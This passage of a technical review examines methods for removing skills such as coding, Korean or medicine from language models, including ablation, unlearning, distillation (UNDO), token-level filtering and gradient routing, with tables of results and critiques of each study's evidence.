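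The families may also be crudely defined. Salomone and colleagues identify each expert by a single number (the Arabic and Spanish families share experts 30 and 86) and disable it in every layer. If a family has the same 16 numbers throughout the network, it probably includes many irrelevant experts, because expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next. Choosing experts separately for each layer might produce families with fewer irrelevant experts.

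The Arabic result also has limits. The table compares languages only with other languages, so it doesn't show whether mathematics survived. Salomone and colleagues confirmed that their method could find known structure in Qwen3, but for this check they report which experts the router uses, not what happens when those experts are removed. They did not test the method on a model known to lack such structure.

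### What redundancy means for removing a skill

Salomone and colleagues also disabled up to 32 of the experts that different kinds of text share most. The MMLU-Pro score fell gradually, by only about 11 points, so other experts could evidently replace much of what the disabled ones did.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied this redundancy in OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers. Each layer has 64 experts, eight of which process each token. At 500 positions in Wikipedia text, the researchers removed active experts from one layer at a time, starting with those the router weighted most heavily. The table shows the average rise in next-token loss for four of the six layers they tested.

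| Active experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (the last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Removing seven of the eight experts multiplied perplexity by only 1.09 in layer 9, but by 1.54 in the last layer. The residual stream still carries the output of the earlier layers, and later layers can partly make up for a missing contribution.

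A skill is hard to remove by disabling a few experts if other parts of the model can do the same work, because those parts must be disabled too. A small effect from one ablation therefore doesn't show that the disabled experts play no part in the skill. Any parts left intact would also help the model relearn the skill faster.

Redundancy can hide side effects as well. Even in the last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02, but in the worst 5% of positions the loss rose by more than 2.6, making the correct token at least about 14 times less likely. Arithmetic matters for only a small share of tokens in ordinary text, so a model could lose it with little change in average loss. A researcher who wants to show that arithmetic survived has to test it directly.

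Engmann and colleagues also tested whether usage statistics predict which experts matter. In OLMoE and two other models, they ranked the active experts by four measures, including how often the router chooses them, then compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked expert. None of the measures reliably predicted the damage in any tested layer. The experiment removed only one expert at a single position, so usage might still predict the importance of whole families. But the result is a reason to doubt that Salomone and colleagues' method, which also relies on router use, finds the experts that matter most to a skill.

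### Neurons important to one domain

An expert may contain neurons for several domains, which would explain why whole experts are hard to match to skills. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* therefore ranks single neurons in six mixture-of-experts models. A neuron *u* has the score

$$I(u) = \lVert w^{out}_u \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t \, n_{u,t})^2}$$

where *n<sub>u,t</sub>* is the neuron's activation on token *t*, *p<sub>t</sub>* is the weight that the router gives to its expert, and the first factor is the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. Unlike the score in selective pruning, this one takes account of how much a neuron can change the residual stream.

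The researchers collected texts on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All except code came in two formats, free text and multiple-choice questions. When they selected the top 6.25% of neurons, two samples from the same domain and format shared 58–74% of them, while samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

They then zeroed the top 10% for each domain. In Qwen3.6, one of the newer models, the scores changed as follows:

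| Test | Intact | Least important 10% off | Neurons found with free text off | Neurons found with multiple choice off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 96.3 | 97.6 | 0.0 | not tested |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | 85.2 | 85.1 | 76.1 | 46.6 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 76.4 | 76.6 | 63.4 | 38.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 83.5 | 83.5 | 77.8 | 70.7 |

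The other five models also lost almost all their coding and mathematical ability. These losses show that the models need the selected neurons, but not that the neurons serve only one domain. The study tested each ablated model only on tasks from the target domain, so it is unknown whether a model without its code neurons could still do mathematics.

There is reason to expect side effects, because the ablations also removed neurons that several groups shared. In the smaller sets of 6.25%, only 28–40% of the neurons belonged to a single group. Some of this sharing is between two formats of the same subject, so these figures overstate the overlap between subjects.

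The format of the texts used to find the neurons matters too. In Qwen3.6, removing neurons found with free-form Chinese text had little effect on the Chinese exam score, while removing those found with multiple-choice questions cut it almost in half. Part of that drop could come from damage to the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions rather than to its Chinese. An English exam in the same format would help to separate the two.

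### Neurons that every ability needs

An ablation can also remove a few neurons that the model needs for almost everything. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes a search for such neurons in 21 models. The researchers added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched them off in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. Most were in the first or last layers, in the matrices that return the feed-forward blocks' output to the residual stream.

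The neurons are critical only in combination. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 18 to about 1.6 million, but switching off any three left it no higher than 25. A pruning experiment could therefore remove three without much harm, then ruin the model by removing the fourth in the next step. Selective pruning caused a sudden collapse of this kind in Llama 2 7B.

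Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are strongly active on every kind of task. They counted each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron and used only four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 30 of these "keystone neurons" among more than 1.2 million. Switching them off reduced the scores on all four kinds of task to zero. They found largely the same neurons with five separate sets of prompts.

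Perplexity may not reveal a collapse in benchmark scores. Without its 126 keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B scored zero on every benchmark, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Zero on MMLU is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably failed to answer in the required form, and its knowledge may have been intact.

A random control is unlikely to catch this problem. If a researcher switches off a random 10% of the neurons, the chance of including four particular ones is about one in 10,000. A targeted ablation is much more likely to include them if it chooses neurons by a score that favours very active ones. The model would then keep working normally after the random ablation but lose its ability to code after the targeted one, which would look like strong evidence for "coding neurons".

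There are several ways to check for this:

- Search for critical neurons in the intact model, and exclude them from the ablation. It is safer to use both methods, because ranking neurons by activation alone missed the critical sets in the *Achilles' Heel* experiments.
- Increase the ablation in small steps, and look for a sudden drop in every ability.
- Restore any critical neurons that the ablation included. If coding returns along with everything else, the ablation wasn't specific to coding.
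- Have the model write ordinary prose and answer simple questions, and read the results.

Replacing activations with their average instead of zero is not a reliable safeguard. When Ji and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all four scores still fell to zero.

### What a convincing claim needs

A researcher who claims to have removed one skill selectively should:

- fix the components, tests and pass mark before running the ablation;
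- compare the result with many random ablations of the same size, matched for the magnitude of the weights, as in the experiment that zeroed coding weights;
- include a control that does equal damage to ordinary text, or show that a different ablation has the opposite effect;
- test the target skill on new material and in more than one format, including tasks that the model has to carry out;
- test the abilities most likely to suffer, such as mathematics when the target is coding;
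- give confidence intervals, using enough questions to detect a meaningful side effect;
- check for neurons that every ability needs;
- retrain the model on the skill and compare it with an oracle, if the claim is that the skill is gone and not just suppressed.

The Command A+ experiment met several of these requirements, but its task benchmarks were small and it included no relearning test. The experiment on coding weights had a better-matched control but ran each condition only once.

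A removal can fail this standard and still be useful. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about train times may not care if removing its coding ability also makes it worse at mathematics. The company only needs the removal to leave intact the abilities the chatbot uses, which is a much weaker requirement than a clean separation of skills.

Developers can also have considerable control over which abilities survive, even if those abilities share many neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* describes removing half of Qwen3's expert neurons. When the researchers ranked the neurons using eleven kinds of text, the model scored only 4.0% on MBPP. When they used only the five kinds that involve writing an answer, it scored 66.8% and kept 80% of its multiple-choice performance on average. Experts designed to be removable may offer even more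 control.

A developer removing a dangerous skill might accept quite large side effects, but not a skill that is easy to bring back, so a weak result on selectivity would matter less than one on relearning.

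## Training a skill away and distilling the result into a new network

Few of the researchers who disabled parts of a model went on to retrain it, but Lee and colleagues built their experiments around retraining. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew which data had taught each skill and could make an oracle for comparison. Then they trained a skill away and measured how quickly retraining brought it back.

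### Korean in one model, multiplication and division in another

The first model has 100 million weights and the architecture of Google's Gemma 2. Lee and colleagues trained it on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove its ability in Korean. They trained its oracle, which has the same architecture, on only the English text.

The second model has 300 million weights. It was trained on English text mixed with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, written as equations or short word problems. The aim was to remove multiplication and division. The oracle's training data had more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

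This second skill is narrow. The numbers in multiplication and division run only from 1 to 20, and no division leaves a remainder, so there are just 400 products and 400 matching divisions. The training data contained half a million such questions, so each calculation came up hundreds of times. A model could memorize the answers, and the test questions must have repeated calculations from the training data. The experiment therefore tests the removal of something between a skill and a list of 800 facts.

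### Three ways to train a skill away

Lee and colleagues tried three existing unlearning methods. Each trains the model on a sum of two loss terms, one for the forget set and one for the retain set.

Gradient difference uses the ordinary prediction loss for both terms, but with a minus sign in front of the first:

$$L = -L_{forget} + L_{retain}$$

Training makes *L* smaller, so it makes the model worse at predicting Korean and keeps it good at predicting English.

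Maximum entropy replaces the first term with a measure of how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from a uniform distribution. This trains the model to treat every token as equally likely when it processes Korean text.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the vectors inside the model instead of its predictions:

$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + a\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

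Here *h* is the vector at a chosen layer, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the same vector in the original model, *x<sub>f</sub>* and *x<sub>r</sub>* are texts from the forget and retain sets, *u* is a random direction, and *c* and *a* are constants. The later layers receive a meaningless vector on Korean text and roughly the same vector as before on English text.

Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each method. The table shows one of the better trade-offs for each method, before any retraining. The language columns give loss per token (higher is worse), and the arithmetic columns give accuracy.

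| Method | English loss | Korean loss | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Gradient difference | 5.08 | 35.1 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 4.99 | 12.4 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 5.46 | 7.3 | 61.5% | 6.8% |

Maximum entropy training achieved its objective, which is to make the model spread its predictions evenly over all tokens. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even predictions give a loss of 12.45. Gradient difference raised the model's loss on Korean far above that. A model can reach such a loss without forgetting any Korean, by giving every Korean character a very low probability.

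In arithmetic, maximum entropy removed 99% of the model's accuracy on the target skill and 9% of its accuracy on the skill it should have kept. RMU removed 92% and 30%, respectively. Even RMU would just pass Salomone and colleagues' one-third rule for side effects, but a model that gets four in ten additions wrong is of little use for arithmetic.

These methods are fast but sensitive to the learning rate. Gradient difference and maximum entropy needed only ten training steps in the arithmetic experiments. When Lee and colleagues raised the learning rate of gradient difference from 7 to 8 millionths, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 83% to 1.5%. At 20 millionths, accuracy on addition and subtraction fell too, to 18%.

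### Copying a model that never learned the skill

None of these objectives trains a model to behave like one that never learned Korean, whose predictions would be neither perfectly uniform nor confidently wrong. If unlearning fails under retraining, these crude objectives might be the cause, so Lee and colleagues tested the ideal objective, which is to behave exactly like the oracle.

They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. The quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

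$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where *p(t)* is the teacher's probability for token *t* and *q(t)* is the student's. If the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. It is zero when the two models agree completely.

The oracle served as the teacher for two students. One started with the weights of the original model, which knew Korean, and the other with random weights. Both trained on English and Korean text, so they learned to react to Korean like a model that had never seen it. The divergence fell almost to zero for both.

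Lee and colleagues then retrained the oracle and the two students on the missing skill for 500 steps. In the language experiment, this used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the number used to train the original model. They repeated the retraining with ten learning rates and kept the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would.

The student that started from the original model relearned the skill much faster than the oracle, at every learning rate and in both experiments. The student that started from random weights relearned it at about the oracle's pace.

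The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs but different starting weights, so the faster relearning must come from what the original model had learned before distillation. Distillation had changed how that model responded to Korean but left much of its knowledge of Korean in the weights.

Behavioural tests can't confirm that a skill is gone, even when a model's behaviour perfectly matches that of a model that never learned it. A model could meet the output-based definition of unlearning in *SoK* and still have the skill.

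The models' outputs matched on the kind of text used in the distillation, but an unusual prompt might still have revealed a difference. To find it, a tester would have to know which prompt to try, whereas retraining needs only examples of the skill.

The same worry applies to distilling into a model that is already trained. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses this approach to remove facts, such as the contents of the Harry Potter books. The teacher is the original model with an added instruction to respond as if it had never known the subject, and the student learns to give similar responses without the instruction. A user therefore can't undo the unlearning by deleting the instruction. But the student starts from weights that contain the facts, just as the faster of the two students started from weights that contained Korean, so I see no reason to assume the facts are gone.

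### Why a random start helps

Someone who already has an oracle doesn't need to imitate it, so Lee and colleagues also tested whether a student with random weights can learn from an imperfect teacher. They took the models that had gone through gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU and distilled each into a new network of the same size, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill.

The new network relearned the skill more slowly than the teacher it had copied, with every method and in both experiments. In some cases it was almost as slow as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic experiment, where the teacher had kept more multiplication and lost more addition than the teachers trained with other methods.

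The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if the teacher's knowledge of Korean no longer affects those outputs, nothing in the training pushes the student to acquire it. In a forum post about the work, Lee and colleagues compare this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know any algebra. The pupils won't learn algebra, even if the teacher knows it well.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later post by the paper's first author, Bruce Lee, explains that most unlearning methods barely change the weights. The structure that supports the skill stays in place, and retraining only has to reconnect it. A network that starts from random weights never had this structure. Lee also points to research on "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both models started from the same weights.

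#### When the outputs give the skill away

Distillation may not fully remove a skill if the teacher's outputs still contain traces of it, as sometimes happens. In a smaller experiment using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, Lee and colleagues trained away a model's ability to tell stories involving trees. The distilled student was still vulnerable to relearning the skill, which they say would not have happened if they had filtered trees out of the training data.

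A preliminary experiment suggests why. The researchers skipped unlearning and left the forget set out of the text used for distillation. The student still performed well on the forget set, because it could learn enough from the teacher's predictions on the remaining text. For example, a teacher trained on text about trees will give the word "tree" some probability whenever a bird in a story needs somewhere to land, even if the next word is "roof".

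The same shortcut worked for Korean because a model almost never needs to predict a Korean word in English text. That makes Korean about the most favourable case for distillation. Coding and mathematics probably overlap more, as stories with and without trees do, so a teacher that can still solve equations in mathematical text may pass on a good deal about programming to the student.

### Damaging the network instead of replacing it

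Training a new network from random weights takes about as long as training the original. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a compromise called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Unlearn the skill with an existing method, such as maximum entropy.
2. Make a copy of the resulting model and damage all its weights.
3. Repair the copy by distilling the undamaged model into it.

The damage follows the formula

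$$\theta_{damaged} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{unlearned} + \alpha\beta N$$

where θ stands for the weights, *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. With α = 0, nothing changes. With α and β both equal to 1, the copy is a new random network.

In most of the experiments β was 0.1, which makes the noise a small part of the damage. Take a weight of 0.5, an α of 0.6 and a noise value of 0.3. The new weight is

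$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.018 = 0.218.$$

Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the weight to 40% of its size. Lee and colleagues found that β matters much less than α and that shrinking without adding noise can also work.

Distillation continued until the copy had regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained skill, or had gone through the training data once. More damage required longer distillation but made the removed skill slower to relearn. Korean became noticeably harder to relearn at an α of 0.2, and its resistance to relearning grew roughly in line with the extra training. Multiplication and division needed an α of at least 0.55 to become noticeably harder to relearn.

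To put a number on robustness, Lee and colleagues compared performance after retraining:

$$R = \frac{P_{UNDO} - P_{unlearned}}{P_{oracle} - P_{unlearned}}$$

Suppose that, after retraining, a model that only went through unlearning solves 80% of the multiplications, the oracle solves 50%, and the UNDO model solves 65%. UNDO has then closed half of the gap between the other two, so *R* is 50%.

#### After 40 and 500 steps of retraining

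Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods before retraining, after 40 steps of retraining and after 500. Two of the other methods are designed to resist retraining. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains toward weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, and RepNoise scrambles the model's internal vectors for the forget set.

Gradient difference and maximum entropy performed well before retraining but deteriorated rapidly once it began. SAM and RepNoise also lost much of their effect under the heavier retraining. UNDO, with an α of 0.6, resisted retraining best at both 40 and 500 steps and came close to the oracle.

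In the discussion below the post, a member of Lee's team mentions that even the oracle, which had never seen multiplication or division, reaches 50% on them under the strongest retraining. This makes sense if the skill is mostly a times table that a model can learn quickly. A score of 50% after retraining is therefore not evidence of a hidden skill in this experiment.

### What the robustness costs

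Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, is as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and takes 60–80% of the compute. It needs labels for only 0.01% of the training data, because the distillation runs on unlabelled text.

The saving may be smaller than this, because Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, and in distillation both the teacher and the student have to process the text. If the two models are the same size, the teacher adds about a third to the compute per step. If each step also covers the same amount of text, 60–80% of the steps takes roughly 80–107% of the compute. A developer could avoid some of the extra compute by storing the teacher's outputs, though they take up a lot of space.

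In the discussion of the post, one critic calls UNDO's results underwhelming because closing half of the gap takes around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. The critic had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. One of the authors replies that no such trade-off existed before and that large companies may have faster ways to distill. Others are surprised that full distillation took as much compute as training from scratch, since it normally takes much less. The author suspects that the original models had too little training, which would make the compute needed for retraining look small by comparison.

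The critic also doubts that unlearning reduces the number of labels needed. A developer could label a small sample, train a classifier on it and use the classifier to filter the rest of the data, which needs no more labels than unlearning does. I think the critic is right about the labels, but the tree experiment shows that filtering alone is not enough if the student learns from a teacher that still has the skill. The developer would have to train a new model directly on the filtered text, which is ordinary data filtering.

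Much of this argument does not apply to companies that already distill their models. Many developers train a large model and distill it into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and adding an unlearning step before the distillation would cost them very little.

### How far the results carry

The experiments have limits. The language model was weak even in English, the language it kept, with a perplexity of about 139. Half of its training text was Korean, whereas a dangerous skill would come from a tiny and scattered part of the data. English and Korean are also about as separate as two skills can be.

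Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion weights, using WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. UNDO made biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.9 points. Other methods balanced robustness and general ability similarly, so UNDO did not have the clear advantage it had shown on the small models.

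This seems to be because the researchers lacked the resources to repair much damage. The table shows the model's MMLU score after distillation for different values of α, without added noise.

| Damage (α) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

An α of 0.6 had worked well in the small models, but it left Gemma-2-2B at the level of guessing. The small models had needed 20–35% of their original training data to recover from that much damage. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on two trillion tokens, so the same share would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues used 300 million. They expect that a company with more compute and the original data would do better, which is plausible but still a prediction. WMDP also tests knowledge more than skill.

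In *Bitter Lessons*, Lee draws a gloomier conclusion from the project. He argues that networks don't store skills in separate pieces, so removing one for good means rebuilding much of the network, and he suspects that no method will ever do this without a lot of compute. He thinks removal requires heavy damage to the network, but that damage alone isn't enough, and he admits he has no formal argument for the underlying assumption.

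Several people in the discussion hoped to get around this by damaging only the weights that matter most to the unwanted skill. One author thought this was more likely to work for facts than for broad abilities such as deception. The ablation experiments suggest that some human languages, such as Indonesian in BLOOM, would also be good candidates. Coding would be much harder to remove because the damage would also impair mathematical ability.

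### Training coding away with the model's own programs

*Reveal and Release* describes an attempt to remove coding from Llama-3-8B-Instruct while keeping its mathematics, without using a new network. The main idea is to have the model itself write the programs in the forget set, because programs collected elsewhere may miss some of what the model has learned about coding and include things it hasn't learned.

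The researchers took the tasks from MBPP and searched automatically for instructions that made the model's answers both correct and varied. After three rounds they had 1,009 different answers, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original dataset.

The unlearning relies on LoRA. The researchers first trained additions to the weights that made the model better at writing these programs. Then they subtracted a multiple of them, on the theory that the opposite of learning to code is forgetting how. To repair the damage, they trained another set on the GSM8K training problems and added it, and finally subtracted a second, smaller dose of coding:

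$$W = W_0 - 4\,\Delta_{code} + \Delta_{maths} - 0.4\,\Delta'_{code}$$

The scores changed at each stage:

| Stage | MBPP+ (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 74.4% |
| After subtracting coding | 4.5% | 59.6% |
| After adding mathematics | 8.5% | 68.2% |
| After subtracting coding again | 0.0% | 65.1% |

The coding score fell to zero, and the mathematics score fell by nine points, to 87% of its original value. The researchers describe this as preserving mathematical ability, which slightly overstates the result. In Mistral-7B, the same procedure also reduced the MBPP+ coding score to zero, but the GSM8K mathematics score rose from 37.6% to 44.1%.

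That rise is hard to interpret because the researchers had trained the model on problems from the same benchmark. The final score therefore reflects both the mathematical ability that survived and the effect of the new training. A different mathematics test would have been more informative, as would giving the intact model the same training.

The programs that the model wrote itself may not have mattered much for coding either. As a baseline, the researchers made a single subtraction based on existing reference solutions. Llama then scored 1.3% on MBPP+ and 65.2% on GSM8K, practically the same result. The self-generated data helped more clearly in their other experiments, such as making a model less toxic.

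#### Why mathematics held up better than under ablation

When Kum and colleagues zeroed the coding weights of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, its GSM8K score fell by 78%. Training coding away did far less harm to mathematics. Practice on GSM8K can't fully explain the difference, because the first subtraction came before any practice and lowered the coding score by 92% but the mathematics score by only 20%.

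A likely explanation is that zeroing a weight disables it for every task, whereas training can make small changes to many weights that together affect programming but largely cancel out for word problems. The model can then lose its coding ability and keep most of its mathematical ability, even if the two share neurons.

The researchers offer some support for this. The changes for coding and for mathematics pointed in mostly different directions, with an overlap of 0.04 on a scale they say runs from 0 to 1. By their formula, however, two identical sets of directions would score only 0.35, so the overlap is about a ninth of the maximum, which is still low but higher than 0.04 suggests.

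Mathematics may have survived because the coding skill did too. A small change that stops a model from writing programs would spare whatever the two skills have in common, which the model could then use to relearn coding. *Reveal and Release* does not test relearning, but its intermediate results suggest this explanation. Adding mathematics raised the MBPP+ score from 4.5% to 8.5%, although the researchers used no programs in that step.

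The same thing happened on a larger scale when the researchers tried to stop the model from recognizing the names of people in a text while keeping its ability to recognize organizations, places, dates and concepts. The first subtraction lowered the model's F1 score for people, which rewards finding the right names without adding wrong ones, from 54 to 25. Training on the other four categories then raised it to 48, even though the examples included no people, so the subtraction had evidently left much of the skill in place. Further rounds lowered the score to 14 and left the other categories close to where they had started or better.

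## Models trained without the skill or with it in a detachable part

Researchers can see what the absence of a skill looks like by studying models that never had it, but the oracles that Lee and colleagues trained were small. Other groups have withheld whole subjects from larger models, or trained a model to store an unwanted subject in a part they could later delete. Both approaches must be planned before training, and somebody has to label the training text. The labels contain mistakes, and neighbouring abilities can suffer.

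### Withholding medicine token by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, leaving out medicine and trying to keep biology. They filtered single tokens because dropping whole documents, as most filters do, wastes useful text and still lets stray passages through. GPT-2, for instance, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training pages.

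They first labelled a sample of documents using features from a sparse autoencoder. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and they also extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the training text. Its predictions differed from the labels on about 11% of tokens.

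Token filtering withholds the words that the classifier marks, which might be the last three in "The nurse inserted the catheter". Loss masking leaves those words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, while removal replaces them with placeholders. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering by either method harmed skill in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of skill in medicine.

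#### Fluent but wrong answers

After some training in answering questions, the largest token-filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and equally well in other subjects. On open-ended health questions, the correctness of their answers, as graded by another language model, fell by a factor of 10 to 20.

The models without the knowledge usually still wrote sentences, but their answers were wrong. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. These answers differ from the fixed refusals of Key Space Detection and from the output of a model that treats every token as equally likely.

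A model trained with medical tokens removed from its data can still learn to refuse medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse health questions, the one trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. They think this is because it only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of filtered models did well at separating medicine from other subjects but did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease.

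#### A larger effect in larger models

To measure the effect of filtering, Rathi and Radford calculated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute spent on the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and around 30 with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

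The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size if developers increase the training data in proportion, so a seven-thousandth of the compute would train a model with only about 20 million weights, while the smallest model in the study had 61 million. Loss also somewhat overstates how well filtering works, because the filtered models got no training in predicting medical words. The exam results are therefore more convincing, though they exist only for the largest model size.

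### Steering a subject into reserved weights

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this removed more of the text they wanted to keep.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and others proposed in 2024, needs fewer correct labels. The model trains on everything, but text marked as unwanted changes only certain weights, which the developer later deletes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 feed-forward neurons for the unwanted material. They then divided the training text into three groups:

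| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as unwanted | all | only the reserved ones |
| Marked as wanted | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| Unmarked | all | all |

The rest of the model learns to work without the reserved weights by training on the wanted text. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

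The original method blocked the training signal at the neurons' activations. This disturbed the updates to other weights and still let some unwanted material reach weights outside the reserved part. SGTM calculates all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

#### Removing Spanish with incomplete labels

The first test targeted a real skill, Spanish. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, deliberately leaving some of the Spanish unlabeled, then deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish. Whatever the share of unlabeled Spanish, the model ended up worse at Spanish than one trained on text from which only the labeled Spanish had been removed.

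SGTM made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unmarked, it was about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

To see how much Spanish got past the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues compared their models with ordinary ones trained on different amounts of Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish was unmarked, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

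$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} = 0.7\%.$$

With filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but that is a tiny range of sizes.

Unmarked Spanish leaks so little because the reserved weights soon become the ones that handle Spanish. Further Spanish text, marked or not, then mostly changes those weights. The inventors of gradient routing call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues found direct evidence for it when they measured which weights each text would change. Spanish stories produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English ones did.

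#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier and allowed one topic per article, so any biology in an article on medicine was not labeled as biology.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. The SGTM model predicted biology worse than either filtered model. It predicted the neighbouring subjects better than the strictly filtered model did, but worse than the weakly filtered one.

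On general topics, it performed like an ordinary model trained with 5–6% less compute. The filtered models did slightly better than an ordinary one on these topics because they were trained with the same compute on only the remaining articles.

In ablation experiments, Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons specific to school subjects in ordinary models, but SGTM concentrated much of a model's biology knowledge in a small set of weights. A lack of separation in ordinary models therefore doesn't rule out producing it through training.

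### Several removable subjects in one model

A developer might want to give virologists a model that knows virology and give everyone else one that doesn't. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a method they call GRAM to train one model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

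Each module adds a small feed-forward block beside the main one in every layer. Virology text passes through both the main block and the virology module. Training on it always updates the module and, in half of the batches, the rest of the model too. General text trains the main network, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on so that the network learns to work with modules on.

GRAM therefore deliberately lets some of the unwanted material into the shared weights. This helps the model's general performance but makes removal less complete, and the developer can choose how often it happens.

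Roland and colleagues measured performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which that model is as good as the one under test. A ratio of 1 means no loss. They first removed topics such as alien encounters from a model trained on children's stories:

| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
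| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The researchers first trained a model without the four topics, then taught it each topic through a separate LoRA adapter. They applied the maximum entropy method to a finished model, and a little retraining almost completely undid its effect.

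The results were similar for the four realistic subjects in a model with 800 million weights. GRAM and the adapters worked nearly as well as filtering, which took five training runs to produce five versions of the model. Retraining on about half a million tokens per subject again reversed most of the effect of maximum entropy.

Several GRAM modules could be switched on at once without making the model worse, unlike several adapters. GRAM also worked better than adapters when labels were missing. When half of the text was unlabelled, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and adapters. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption, but they haven't tested that explanation directly.

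In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the loss on removed subjects grew with model size for filtering, GRAM and adapters, while the loss on retained subjects stayed small. The researchers trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

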